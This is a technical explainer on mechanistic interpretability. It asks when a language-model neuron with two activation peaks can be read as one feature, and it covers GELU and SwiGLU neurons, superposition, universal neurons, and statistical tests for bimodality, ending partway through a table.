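# When a neuron with two activation peaks can be read as one feature

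## What does it mean for one neuron to stand for one feature?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Nearly all current models are transformers, which have many stacked layers. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside them, and nobody decides in advance what each part should do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts do after training. The smallest part they usually study is the neuron, a unit that takes a single numerical value at each token.

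Some neurons have bimodal activations, meaning that the distribution of their values has two separate peaks. Such a neuron stays near one value on most text and near a clearly different value on one kind of text, such as French. Calling it "the French neuron" makes several claims at once, and separating them requires some background on what a neuron computes and what researchers mean by a feature.

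### What a neuron computes

At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds something to it. The layer's attention component moves information between token positions, while its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The word "table" is spelled the same in French and English, so an MLP neuron can take different values on the two only because attention in earlier layers has already mixed in information from the surrounding words.

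The neurons here are the hidden units of the MLP. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies models from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest of these has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons.

Each neuron has an input weight vector, a bias and an output weight vector. The model multiplies the input weights entry by entry with the residual stream, which it has first rescaled, and sums the products (a dot product). It adds the bias. The result is the pre-activation. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, and the model multiplies the output weights by that activation and adds them to the residual stream. In symbols:

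$$z = \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \gamma(\mathbf{h}) + b, \qquad a = \text{GELU}(z), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} + \dots$$

Here **h** is the residual stream at one token, γ the rescaling step, *b* the bias, *z* the pre-activation and *a* the activation. The dots stand for the contributions of the layer's other neurons and a shared bias vector.

GELU is the nonlinear function in GPT-2 and Pythia, the models behind most of the classic work on single neurons. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as GELU(*x*) = *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at or below *x*. The function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative values to nearly zero. In between, its output dips to about −0.17. Pre-activations of −3 and −6 therefore produce nearly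 equal outputs.

As a toy example that leaves out the rescaling, suppose a neuron has input weights (0.5, 1, −0.5), bias −1 and output weights (0.2, 0, −0.4). If the residual stream is (1, 2, −1) on a token of French text, the dot product is 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3, the pre-activation is 2, and the activation is 2 × 0.977, or about 1.95. The neuron then adds (0.39, 0, −0.78) to the stream. If the stream is (1, −0.5, 1) on a token of English text, the dot product is −0.5, the pre-activation is −1.5, and the activation is about −0.10. The neuron then adds (−0.02, 0, 0.04), which is almost nothing.

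Many newer models use a variant of the GPT-2 formula. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives both the GPT-2 formula and the one for Meta's Llama models, which have no bias terms and compute each activation as the product of two quantities, each with its own input weights. A neuron of this type can have a large negative activation as well as a large positive one, which makes it harder to describe as "on" or "off".

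### Why single neurons are a candidate at all

The activations of an MLP layer at one token form a vector with one entry per neuron. Mathematically, any other set of axes would describe that vector equally well, so we need a reason to pay attention to the neuron axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard answer. It starts with parts of a network where no nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates, such as the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If we multiply those vectors by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, every coordinate changes its meaning but the model's outputs stay exactly the same, so no single coordinate there has special status.

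Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP changes what the network computes, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. Two neurons with pre-activations (2, −2) have activations of about (1.95, −0.05). If you rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply GELU and rotate back, the result is about (2.00, −2.00). Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind, because it only makes sense to ask whether an axis is interpretable if the basis is privileged. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training but does not force them to.

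In 2022 Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons rarely line up with features in large language models. Much of the field then moved to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of many learned directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued for going back to neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a grammar task, choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", and looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when all other units are set to their average values. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, where no nonlinear function singles out the axes. With an improved method for ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely,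 which made neurons comparable to the features of sparse autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Their comparison uses four sets of template sentences, and a neuron in a small circuit for verb agreement may well do something unrelated on other text. The result is a good reason to treat neurons as a serious unit of analysis, but it doesn't show how many of them have a single meaning.

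### What counts as a feature

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would admit "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical regularity that nobody has yet described. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a problem when asking whether a neuron stands for a feature, because the definition presupposes neurons that do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still described satisfying formal definitions as elusive, but added that a confused concept can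 be useful in practice.

The question is difficult partly because researchers use "feature" for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that carries the information, and its content, the condition in the world that it represents. A neuron or a direction in activation space is a vehicle, while French or positive sentiment is a content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activation space, which is a vehicle. Yan and colleagues likewise reserve "feature" for the internal activations and call the property of the input a "concept". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons,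 linear directions and circuit components among the things called features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

When we ask whether a neuron stands for a feature, "feature" must mean the content being represented. If it meant the vehicle that represents the content, we would be asking whether one vehicle is another. Gurnee and colleagues give a workable definition of a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. A drawback is that a neuron may respond to one coherent property for which people have no word. Failing to find a name for what a neuron responds to therefore does not by itself show that it responds to several things.

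### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Which label fits a neuron depends on how broadly one defines a feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. Similarly, a neuron that activates strongly on French and Italian text is monosemantic if "Romance language" counts as one feature, but not if the feature of interest is French.

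The second definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as "unrelated", and some researchers think that others have applied the word too freely. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's (2026) proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have a single feature that investigators missed. The proposal also carries a risk, because an ingenious investigator can find something in common between the items on almost any list. A description is more convincing if someone settles on it before looking at how the neuron responds to new text.

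Superposition is a property of a whole layer or vector space, while polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron. A model has features in superposition when it represents more features than the space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove that its layer represents more features than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

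### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "this neuron stands for French" may mean that the neuron's activation is high whenever the text is French, that the text is French whenever the activation is high, or that no other neuron or direction in the model holds the same information. A neuron is monosemantic if the first two are true, even if other neurons or directions also hold that information.

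A small table with invented numbers shows the difference. Elhage and colleagues treat a layer's activations as a sum in which each feature present contributes its own direction. Each column of the table is one feature's direction, and each row is a neuron.

| | French | Python code | "social security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
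| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A neuron responds to a feature if the cell in the neuron's row and the feature's column is not zero. It responds to no other feature if the rest of its row is zero, and it is the feature's only carrier in the layer if the rest of the column is zero. Neuron A is monosemantic for French, but neuron B also carries French. Only neuron C carries Python code, even though it is polysemantic. The table leaves out other layers and assumes that features combine by addition, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

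Published definitions do not always distinguish rows from columns. Yan and colleagues describe a monosemantic neuron as forming a one-to-one correlation with a concept, which, read plainly, rules out a second neuron for the same concept. But their formal condition requires only that all the inputs that activate the neuron share one concept, and neurons A and B both meet it. The condition also assigns each input exactly one concept, so it cannot classify a French sentence in the past tense as both French and past tense.

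The claim that a neuron is the only carrier of a feature is by far the hardest to support. Gurnee and colleagues note that their method, which searches for the few neurons that best predict a feature, can miss important neurons that duplicate the ones it has found. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Finding a direction that controls refusal doesn't show that it is the only one. But reading a neuron as one feature doesn't require this claim, since two neurons can both be monosemantic for French.

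### The two-peaked neuron

Suppose that a researcher runs the neuron from the numerical example on 1,000 tokens of English and 1,000 tokens of French and sorts the tokens by activation. The counts, again invented, might look like this:

| Activation | English tokens | French tokens |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 960 | 30 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 30 | 120 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 10 | 700 |
| above 2.5 | 0 | 150 |

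Together, the two columns have one peak near zero and another around 2, with few tokens in between. The language of the text accounts for nearly all of the split. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like this in the Pythia models, including one for French. They thought these neurons were genuinely monosemantic but said this was extremely difficult to prove.

The counts are good evidence that the neuron responds to French. They provide almost no evidence about whether it responds to anything else, because the sample contained only two languages. The neuron might activate just as strongly on Catalan, recipes or some rare string of characters that no one thought to include. The counts also don't show that the rest of the model uses the difference in activation. The question is what further evidence, from other inputs and from the model's behaviour, would justify saying that a neuron with two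 peaks stands for exactly one feature.

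## Why would a neuron for one feature have two peaks?

We should expect two peaks from a neuron whose input depends mainly on one feature that is either present or absent. The argument is about the pre-activation, the weighted sum before GELU, because statistics has a good deal to say about the shape of sums. It has five premises:

1. The residual stream is roughly a sum of feature directions, so the pre-activation is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, plus the bias.
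2. One feature contributes far more than any other.
3. That feature is on or off, and when it is on it always has about the same strength.
4. The other contributions are small, numerous and roughly independent of one another.
5. The other contributions are also independent of the dominant feature.

Let *f* be 1 on tokens where the dominant feature is present and 0 elsewhere, let *c* be its contribution, and let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the contributions of the other features. Then

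$$z = b + c f + \sum_i r_i$$

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent quantities has approximately a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On tokens without the dominant feature, the pre-activation therefore follows a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. On tokens with the feature, it follows the same curve moved along by *c*. If *p* is the feature's base rate, the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it is present, the neuron's values over all tokens follow a mixture of the two:

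$$z \sim (1-p)\,N(\mu, \sigma^2) + p\,N(\mu + c, \sigma^2)$$

Suppose that 400 weak features each appear on half of all tokens, and that 200 of them contribute +0.1 and the other 200 contribute −0.1. Each has a variance of 0.0025, so together they have a variance of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 1. A further feature that contributes 5 then separates the two bell curves by 5σ. Without that feature, only one bell curve remains, as we would expect for a neuron that many features influence weakly.

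If the two curves are centred at −3 and 2, GELU squeezes the lower one into a narrow spike just below zero and leaves the upper one almost unchanged.

### How far apart the two curves must be

Ray and Lindsay (2005) point out in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* that a mixture of two bell curves can have a single peak if the two are similar. An analyst who sees only the merged shape could be looking at two normally distributed groups or one group that is not normally distributed. Whether a second peak appears depends on the distance between the means and the share of the data in each group. A share near 0 or 1 tends to make a second peak less likely.

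For curves of equal spread the condition is easy to derive. Measure positions *x* from the lower mean in units of σ, and let *d* be the gap between the means in the same units. The mixture's density is level wherever the downward slope of one curve cancels the upward slope of the other, which happens when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{d-x}\, e^{\,d(d/2 - x)}$$

If the right-hand side rises steadily with *x*, each base rate gives only one level point, and the mixture has one peak. The right-hand side falls over some range only if *x*(*d* − *x*) = 1 has two solutions, which requires *d* to be greater than 2. Some base rates then give three level points, namely two peaks and the dip between them. The smallest such base rate drops quickly as *d* grows.

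| Gap between the means | Smallest base rate with a second peak |
|---|---|
| 2σ or less | none |
| 2.5σ | 38% |
| 3σ | 19% |
| 4σ | 1.3% |
| 5σ | 0.024% |

With equal amounts of French and English text, any gap above 2σ produces two peaks. If French makes up only 1% of the tokens, the gap must be above about 4.1σ. Adding French text to the sample can therefore give a one-peaked neuron a second peak without changing the model.

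At a base rate of 1%, a gap of 4σ gives only a shoulder. The density keeps falling from the main peak, but it is almost flat between 3.5σ and 4σ above the lower mean. A gap of 5σ gives a second peak, and the density in the dip before it is about half the density at that peak. The second peak is only about a hundredth as tall as the first, so it would be hard to see on an ordinary histogram.

The neuron with the 4σ gap still detects the feature well. If we count it as "on" when its pre-activation is more than 3σ above the lower mean, it is on for 84% of the tokens with the feature, and 86% of the tokens that turn it on have the feature. So a rare feature can have a dedicated neuron with no visible second peak, and a search for two-peaked neurons would miss that neuron.

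The number of peaks is also a poor guide to how many features are involved. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a mixture of *k* bell curves along a line has at most *k* peaks. Three peaks would therefore rule out a mixture of two bell curves, but two peaks could still come from a mixture of five, because features that raise the neuron's activation by similar amounts can share a peak.

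### Where the premises fail

Many features come in degrees. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from 64 inputs. Each feature was absent from most samples, and when it was present, its strength was drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if, when they presented each feature alone and summed the neuron's responses, more than 99.9% of the total came from a single feature. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron and five had two.

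These neurons are about as monosemantic as a neuron can be, but their features vary in strength, and the argument for two peaks applies only to features with a fixed strength. If we add normal noise to a feature with evenly spread strengths, the resulting distribution has exactly one peak, whatever the base rate and however large the neuron's weight. Activations on tokens with the feature are spread over the whole range from the "off" level to the maximum, so they form a long shelf instead of a second peak.

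Dependence between features can cause the opposite problem by producing two peaks when no single feature dominates. Suppose that 50 weak features, such as those for brackets, indentation and variable names, all appear in the sample's source code and in none of its other text. If each contributes 0.1, together they move the pre-activation by 5, as much as one strong feature would. The two peaks separate code from other text, so someone might reasonably call this a code neuron. But it would also respond partially to text with brackets and no code, and the histogram doesn't show this because the sample contains no such text.

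Dependence can also change the shape of the upper curve. If differences in topic and style affect the neuron more in French text than in English, the upper curve will be wider than the lower one. The 2σ rule assumes equal spreads, so it would no longer apply exactly.

A few strong features can also spoil the bell shape. Two independent features that contribute 5 and 10 split the tokens into four groups (neither feature, only the first, only the second, or both), which can produce up to four peaks. Rare features can spoil it too, because the central limit theorem works well only if many contributions vary at once. If each of the 400 weak features in the earlier example appeared on 1% of tokens instead of half, a token would have only four of them on average. Their sum would usually take one of a handful of values, too few to approximate a smooth bell.

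Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested the bell-curve premise on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used five collections of labeled text, such as news articles marked as world, sports, business or science and technology, and examined each unit's values within one category at a time. The values were close to symmetric on average in all five collections. The researchers counted a unit's values as close enough to normal if the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a normal one was at most 0.1. Between 91% and more than 99.9% of units met this criterion, depending on the collection.

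That tolerance is so loose that an equal mixture of two bell curves 4σ apart, which has two obvious peaks, would just pass, with a largest gap of 0.099. It's unlikely that many units had this shape, though, because their average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the two-peaked mixture would have 1.7. A more serious limitation here is that Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's output vector, not for a hidden unit of the MLP. Their results suggest that sums inside a large model are often close to normal once the category is fixed, but they didn't test MLP pre-activations directly.

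The study also found that, in the highest-ranked units, the values for different news categories often had different means and overlapped only a little. The researchers took this as a sign that one unit carries several concepts, each in its own range of values. Part of their evidence for polysemanticity is weak. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top-ranked units for positive film reviews were also top-ranked for negative ones, but they ranked units by how large their values get, so a unit with large values on all text would rank highly for both. Still, a unit with a different mean for each of four topics does not have one on-or-off feature, even if the values for each topic form a bell curve.

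### Why two levels might be useful

The argument so far has assumed that a feature is either on or off, but the model's evidence for a feature usually comes in degrees. For example, a model could recognise Python code from indentation and keywords such as "def" and "import", using attention to gather this evidence from earlier tokens. It would have far more evidence by the tenth line of a file than on the first.

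The best predictions hardly depend on this difference. They should barely change with more evidence once the text is clearly Python, or with one stray "import" in an English sentence. A useful signal would therefore stay near zero until the evidence passes some level (thresholding) and stop growing when there is plenty of evidence (saturation). Together, thresholding and saturation turn graded evidence into a nearly on-or-off feature.

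A single GELU neuron with a negative bias can do the thresholding. It can't saturate, because GELU has no upper limit, but two neurons can do it together. Let *e* be the amount of evidence. Give one neuron a bias of −2 and the other a bias of −5, and give them opposite output weights, so that their combined contribution is proportional to

$$\text{GELU}(e - 2) - \text{GELU}(e - 5)$$

The output is about −0.05 with no evidence, about 0.89 when *e* is 3, and about 3.00 when *e* is 5, 8 or 12. A neuron in a later layer that takes this output as input receives two levels, with a fairly narrow transition between them.

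The two sharpening neurons need not have two peaks themselves. The first neuron's activation keeps growing with the evidence, from about 3 when *e* is 5 to about 10 when *e* is 12. We might therefore expect clear bimodality after a model has identified the kind of text it is processing, and less in the neurons that identify it.

This is a conjecture about what would help prediction, and it suits some features much better than others. It suits a feature for Python code, because a document is usually either in Python or not, and the answer stays the same for hundreds of tokens. It is less plausible for a feature that tracks whether a sentence is about to end, since that is often uncertain and a model that rounded the evidence to "yes" or "no" would lose information it needs.

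### What neurons that recur across models look like

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined the shape of pre-activations across whole models. They asked whether models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same neurons. They suspected that any neurons that recurred across models, which they called universal, would be more likely to be monosemantic.

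They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random seed. For every neuron in one copy, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of varied text. They kept the best match in each copy. Some correlation will turn up by chance in a search this large, so they repeated it after randomly rotating each layer's activations, which destroys any special status of the neuron axes. The difference between the two results, averaged over the other copies, is a neuron's excess correlation:

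$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m} \right)$$

Here *M* is the set of other copies, ρ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of copy *m*, and the bar marks the rotated version. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and the rotated ones average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but they noted that no principled threshold exists.

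In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had large negative biases and were active on few tokens. This resembles the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic neurons had positive ones.

The universal neurons' pre-activations had very high skewness and kurtosis. To calculate skewness, take each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, cube it and average the results. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the cube. A long upper tail gives positive skewness, and rare extreme values give high kurtosis. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3, although some papers, such as *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), subtract 3 from the kurtosis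 so that a normal distribution scores 0. Non-universal neurons usually had skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3.

This fits the argument about sums. Most neurons' activations look like sums of many weak contributions, while those of a small minority are usually low and occasionally very high. But neither statistic measures the number of peaks, as a few calculated cases show.

| Distribution | Peaks | Skewness | Kurtosis |
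|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Two bells 4σ apart, 1% in the upper one | 1 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Two bells 5σ apart, 1% in the upper one | 2 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Two bells 5σ apart, half in each | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

The exponential distribution has the highest skewness and kurtosis in the table, even though it falls steadily from its only peak. The most obviously two-peaked case has the lowest kurtosis. A long tail shows that a neuron takes unusually high values on a few tokens, but not that those values gather around a second level, as they should if an on-or-off feature causes them.

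A neuron can also have a dominant feature when its kurtosis is near 3. If a feature appears on one token in 100,000 and raises the pre-activation by 5σ, the kurtosis is about 3.01. In practice, such a neuron would be indistinguishable from the majority of neurons, whose distributions have a single bell shape.

Kurtosis is still used to find candidate neurons. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to look for language-specific neurons in multilingual models, but applies it to scores for how relevant a neuron is to each language, not to activations. This method looks for concentrated or heavy-tailed scores and doesn't show whether a neuron has two activation levels.

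### Does recurring across models make a neuron monosemantic?

The best evidence that universal neurons have clear meanings comes from what they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which labels every token by whether it has some property. A test's score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the labels explain. They found neurons for particular words, 18 of the 26 letters, a comma in the previous token, and places in Canada or Japan. Some were active throughout medical texts or text in languages other than English.

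Low scores on such a test are hard to interpret when the feature is rare. In the mixture with a 5σ gap and a base rate of 1%, a perfectly correct label accounts for only 20% of the variance in the pre-activation. The other 80% is variation within the two bell curves. With a base rate of 50%, the same label would account for 86%.

Recurrence across training runs is much more indirect evidence. If several runs independently produce a neuron with nearly the same activations, its behaviour is probably useful for predicting text and not an accident of one run. The neuron is then more likely to have an interpretable role, but that role doesn't have to be a single on-or-off feature. Some of the universal neurons respond to a token's position in the text, in various patterns, and others seem to adjust how confident the model's prediction is.

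Rare events also have little effect on correlation. Suppose a neuron's main feature is present on 5% of tokens, with a 5σ gap between the peaks, and an unrelated second feature raises its activation just as much on one token in 10,000. The second feature accounts for about 0.1% of the neuron's variance. Copies of the neuron in other models could each have a different second feature and still correlate almost perfectly.

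Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility. They found surprisingly many neurons within a single model that seemed to duplicate one another. One possible explanation they give is that the duplicates are polysemantic, responding to the same common features but each to its own set of rarer ones. Very few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, which they take as evidence for this explanation, but also for another in which several neurons compute the same feature with independent errors.

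## How are the two peaks measured?

A histogram of a neuron's activations can have two peaks when a histogram of its pre-activations has one, or the reverse, so an analyst has to decide which to plot before choosing a statistic. The choice of text also matters, because a second peak that is obvious in one sample can be almost undetectable in another.

### Pre-activations or activations

GELU maps a pre-activation of −4 to about −0.0001, −2 to about −0.05 and 2 to about 1.95. A histogram of activations therefore has a tall spike near zero for almost any neuron, whatever it responds to. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large spike around zero in both the language and the vision parts of the models it examines.

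The spike can come with a false second peak that no feature causes. Suppose a neuron has no dominant feature and its pre-activations follow a single bell curve with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. In a histogram of its activations with bins 0.01 wide, about 25% of tokens fall in the bin just below zero, 3% in the bin from −0.12 to −0.11, and 8% in the lowest bin, from −0.17 to −0.16. The lowest bin forms a second peak because GELU is flat at its minimum, so a range of pre-activations around −0.75 produces nearly the same output.

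GELU can also hide a real second peak. If a feature moves the pre-activation from −6 to −3, the pre-activations have two clear peaks, but the activations differ by only 0.004. The pre-activation histogram is therefore the one to use for counting peaks. The activations still matter for the neuron's effect, because the feature barely changes the neuron's output if both peaks lie far below zero.

The number of peaks can also depend on whether each data point is a token or a whole passage. In their work on sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues suggest averaging a neuron's activations over each sequence for features such as the language of a text. This reduces the spread within each group. If 25 tokens varied independently, their average would have a fifth of the spread of a single token, so a gap of 1.5σ between French and English would become 7.5σ. Tokens in the same passage are not independent,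 so the real effect is smaller, but it can still turn one peak into two. Averaging can also hide structure. A neuron that is on for French nouns and off for other French words would have one intermediate level on French passages. Gurnee and colleagues warn that averages can't separate a French-noun feature from a French-verb feature.

### Gated neurons in newer models

Many newer models compute each activation from two weighted sums. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a tool for inspecting such neurons and give the formula for SwiGLU, the version in the Llama and OLMo models:

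$$a = \text{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Here *g* is the gate sum and *u* is the second sum. Swish has a minimum of about −0.28 and nearly the same shape as GELU. The activation is positive when *g* and *u* have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so each sign of the activation can occur in two ways.

Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again". Over about 20 million tokens, the gate sum was positive and the second sum negative 67.7% of the time, which gives a negative activation. Both sums were negative 17.3% of the time, and the strongest activations in this group came largely where "again" was a plausible next word. The researchers found no obvious pattern when both sums were positive. A histogram of the activation would combine the both-negative and both-positive groups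 on the positive side, although only the both-negative group has a clear interpretation.

A gated neuron's activation can also have one peak when its gate has two. Suppose the gate sum is about −4 on English and about 4 on French, while the second sum follows a standard normal distribution on both. Swish turns the gate values into about −0.07 and 3.93. Multiplying these by the second sum gives activations that stay very close to zero on English and spread widely around zero on French. The activation histogram has a single peak with long tails, even though the gate separates the languages perfectly. Analysts should therefore plot the two sums separately, or against each other.

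High kurtosis is even less informative here than in GPT-2. The product of two independent standard normal variables has a kurtosis of 9, although it has a single peak at zero and no dominant feature.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Across seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, the gate value after Swish was positive about 25% of the time, while the full product was positive about 50% of the time in every language. Earlier methods looked for language neurons by counting how often a neuron is positive, and this count barely distinguishes languages when applied to the product. Of the neurons that the study assigned to English alone, 63% to 72% had a negative average gate value on English text, so an analyst who looked only for a high "on" level would miss them.

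### Scores and tests for a second peak

Hartigan's dip statistic, which dates from 1985, measures how far a sample is from having a single peak. It uses the cumulative distribution, the share of values at or below each point *x*. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes the curve steepen again. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, give the definition as

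$$\text{Dip}(F_N) = \inf_{G \in \mathcal{U}} \; \sup_x \left| F_N(x) - G(x) \right|$$

where *F*ₙ is the cumulative distribution of the *N* values and 𝒰 is the set of all one-peaked cumulative distributions. For each candidate *G*, we find its largest vertical distance from the data, and the dip is the smallest of these distances. It cannot exceed 0.25.

Analysts judge whether a dip is significant by comparing it with the dips of same-sized samples from a uniform distribution. Bauer, Leiber and colleagues fitted a formula for the resulting p-values in *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (2023). The formula gives critical values at the 5% level of about 0.037 for 200 values, 0.017 for 1,000 and 0.0054 for 10,000. The test is conservative because the uniform distribution is a borderline case between one peak and several. In simulations by Di Martino and colleagues, the test wrongly flagged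 at most 0.3% of samples from a bell curve as having more than one peak.

The bimodality coefficient needs only the skewness and kurtosis:

$$BC = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}}$$

The formula for samples adds a small correction for sample size. A uniform distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.556, and analysts usually take a higher score as a sign of two peaks. A normal distribution scores 0.33, and a distribution split equally between two exact values scores 1. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) points out that the coefficient has no proper significance test.

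Mixture fits work differently. The analyst fits one bell curve to the data, then a mixture of two, and asks whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters. One curve has two parameters (a mean and a standard deviation), and a mixture of two has five. *Identification of novel targets for breast cancer by exploring gene switches* makes this comparison for gene activity with Akaike's information criterion:

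$$AIC = 2k - 2\log L$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The model with the lower AIC is preferred. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2*k* with *k* log *n*, where *n* is the sample size, so it penalises extra parameters more heavily in large samples. *KitBase Expanded*, a study of mutations in rice, treats a BIC difference above 10 as strong evidence for two components.

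Skewness and kurtosis on their own are the weakest option, because neither measures the number of peaks. If data come from two equally wide normal distributions and one of them holds about 21% of the data, the kurtosis is 3, the same as for a single normal distribution, however far apart the two are. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* dropped kurtosis from its method because, in its simulations, two groups of unequal size often had a kurtosis close to that of a normal distribution.

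### A feature on 1% of tokens

Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution on 99% of tokens and a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1 on the other 1%. The density has two peaks, near 0 and 6, with a low point near 3.9. The density at the second peak is about six times the density at the low point.

The bimodality coefficient misses this completely. With *p* = 0.01 and a gap of 6, the variance is 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 36 = 1.356. The third and fourth central moments are 2.096 and 17.59, so

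$$\text{skewness} = \frac{2.096}{1.356^{1.5}} \approx 1.33, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{17.59}{1.356^{2}} \approx 9.56, \qquad BC = \frac{1.33^2+1}{9.56} \approx 0.29$$

This two-peaked distribution scores lower than a single bell curve because its long upper tail raises the kurtosis faster than the squared skewness. At this base rate, a second peak appears when the gap reaches 4.1σ, but the coefficient doesn't pass 5/9 until the gap reaches about 11.5σ.

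The dip test fails for a different reason. The dip is the largest gap between the mixture's cumulative distribution and that of the closest one-peaked distribution. With a minority of 1%, this gap is at most half of that, or 0.005, and for this mixture it is about 0.001. With 1,000 tokens, the critical value is 0.017, so the test has practically no chance of detecting the second peak. By Bauer and colleagues' formula, the critical value falls to 0.001 only at about 280,000 tokens.

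A mixture fit does much better. For 1,000 tokens from this distribution, AIC is on average nearly 190 points lower with two components than with one, even though only about ten of the tokens come from the upper curve. Those ten values are so improbable under a single bell curve that they account for most of the difference.

The results change considerably if the feature is more common in the sample. In the table, the gap stays at 6σ and only the share of tokens with the feature varies.

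| Share with the feature | Skewness | Kurtosis | Bimodality coefficient | Dip | Tokens at which the dip becomes significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.33 | 9.56 | 0.29 | 0.001 | about 280,000 |
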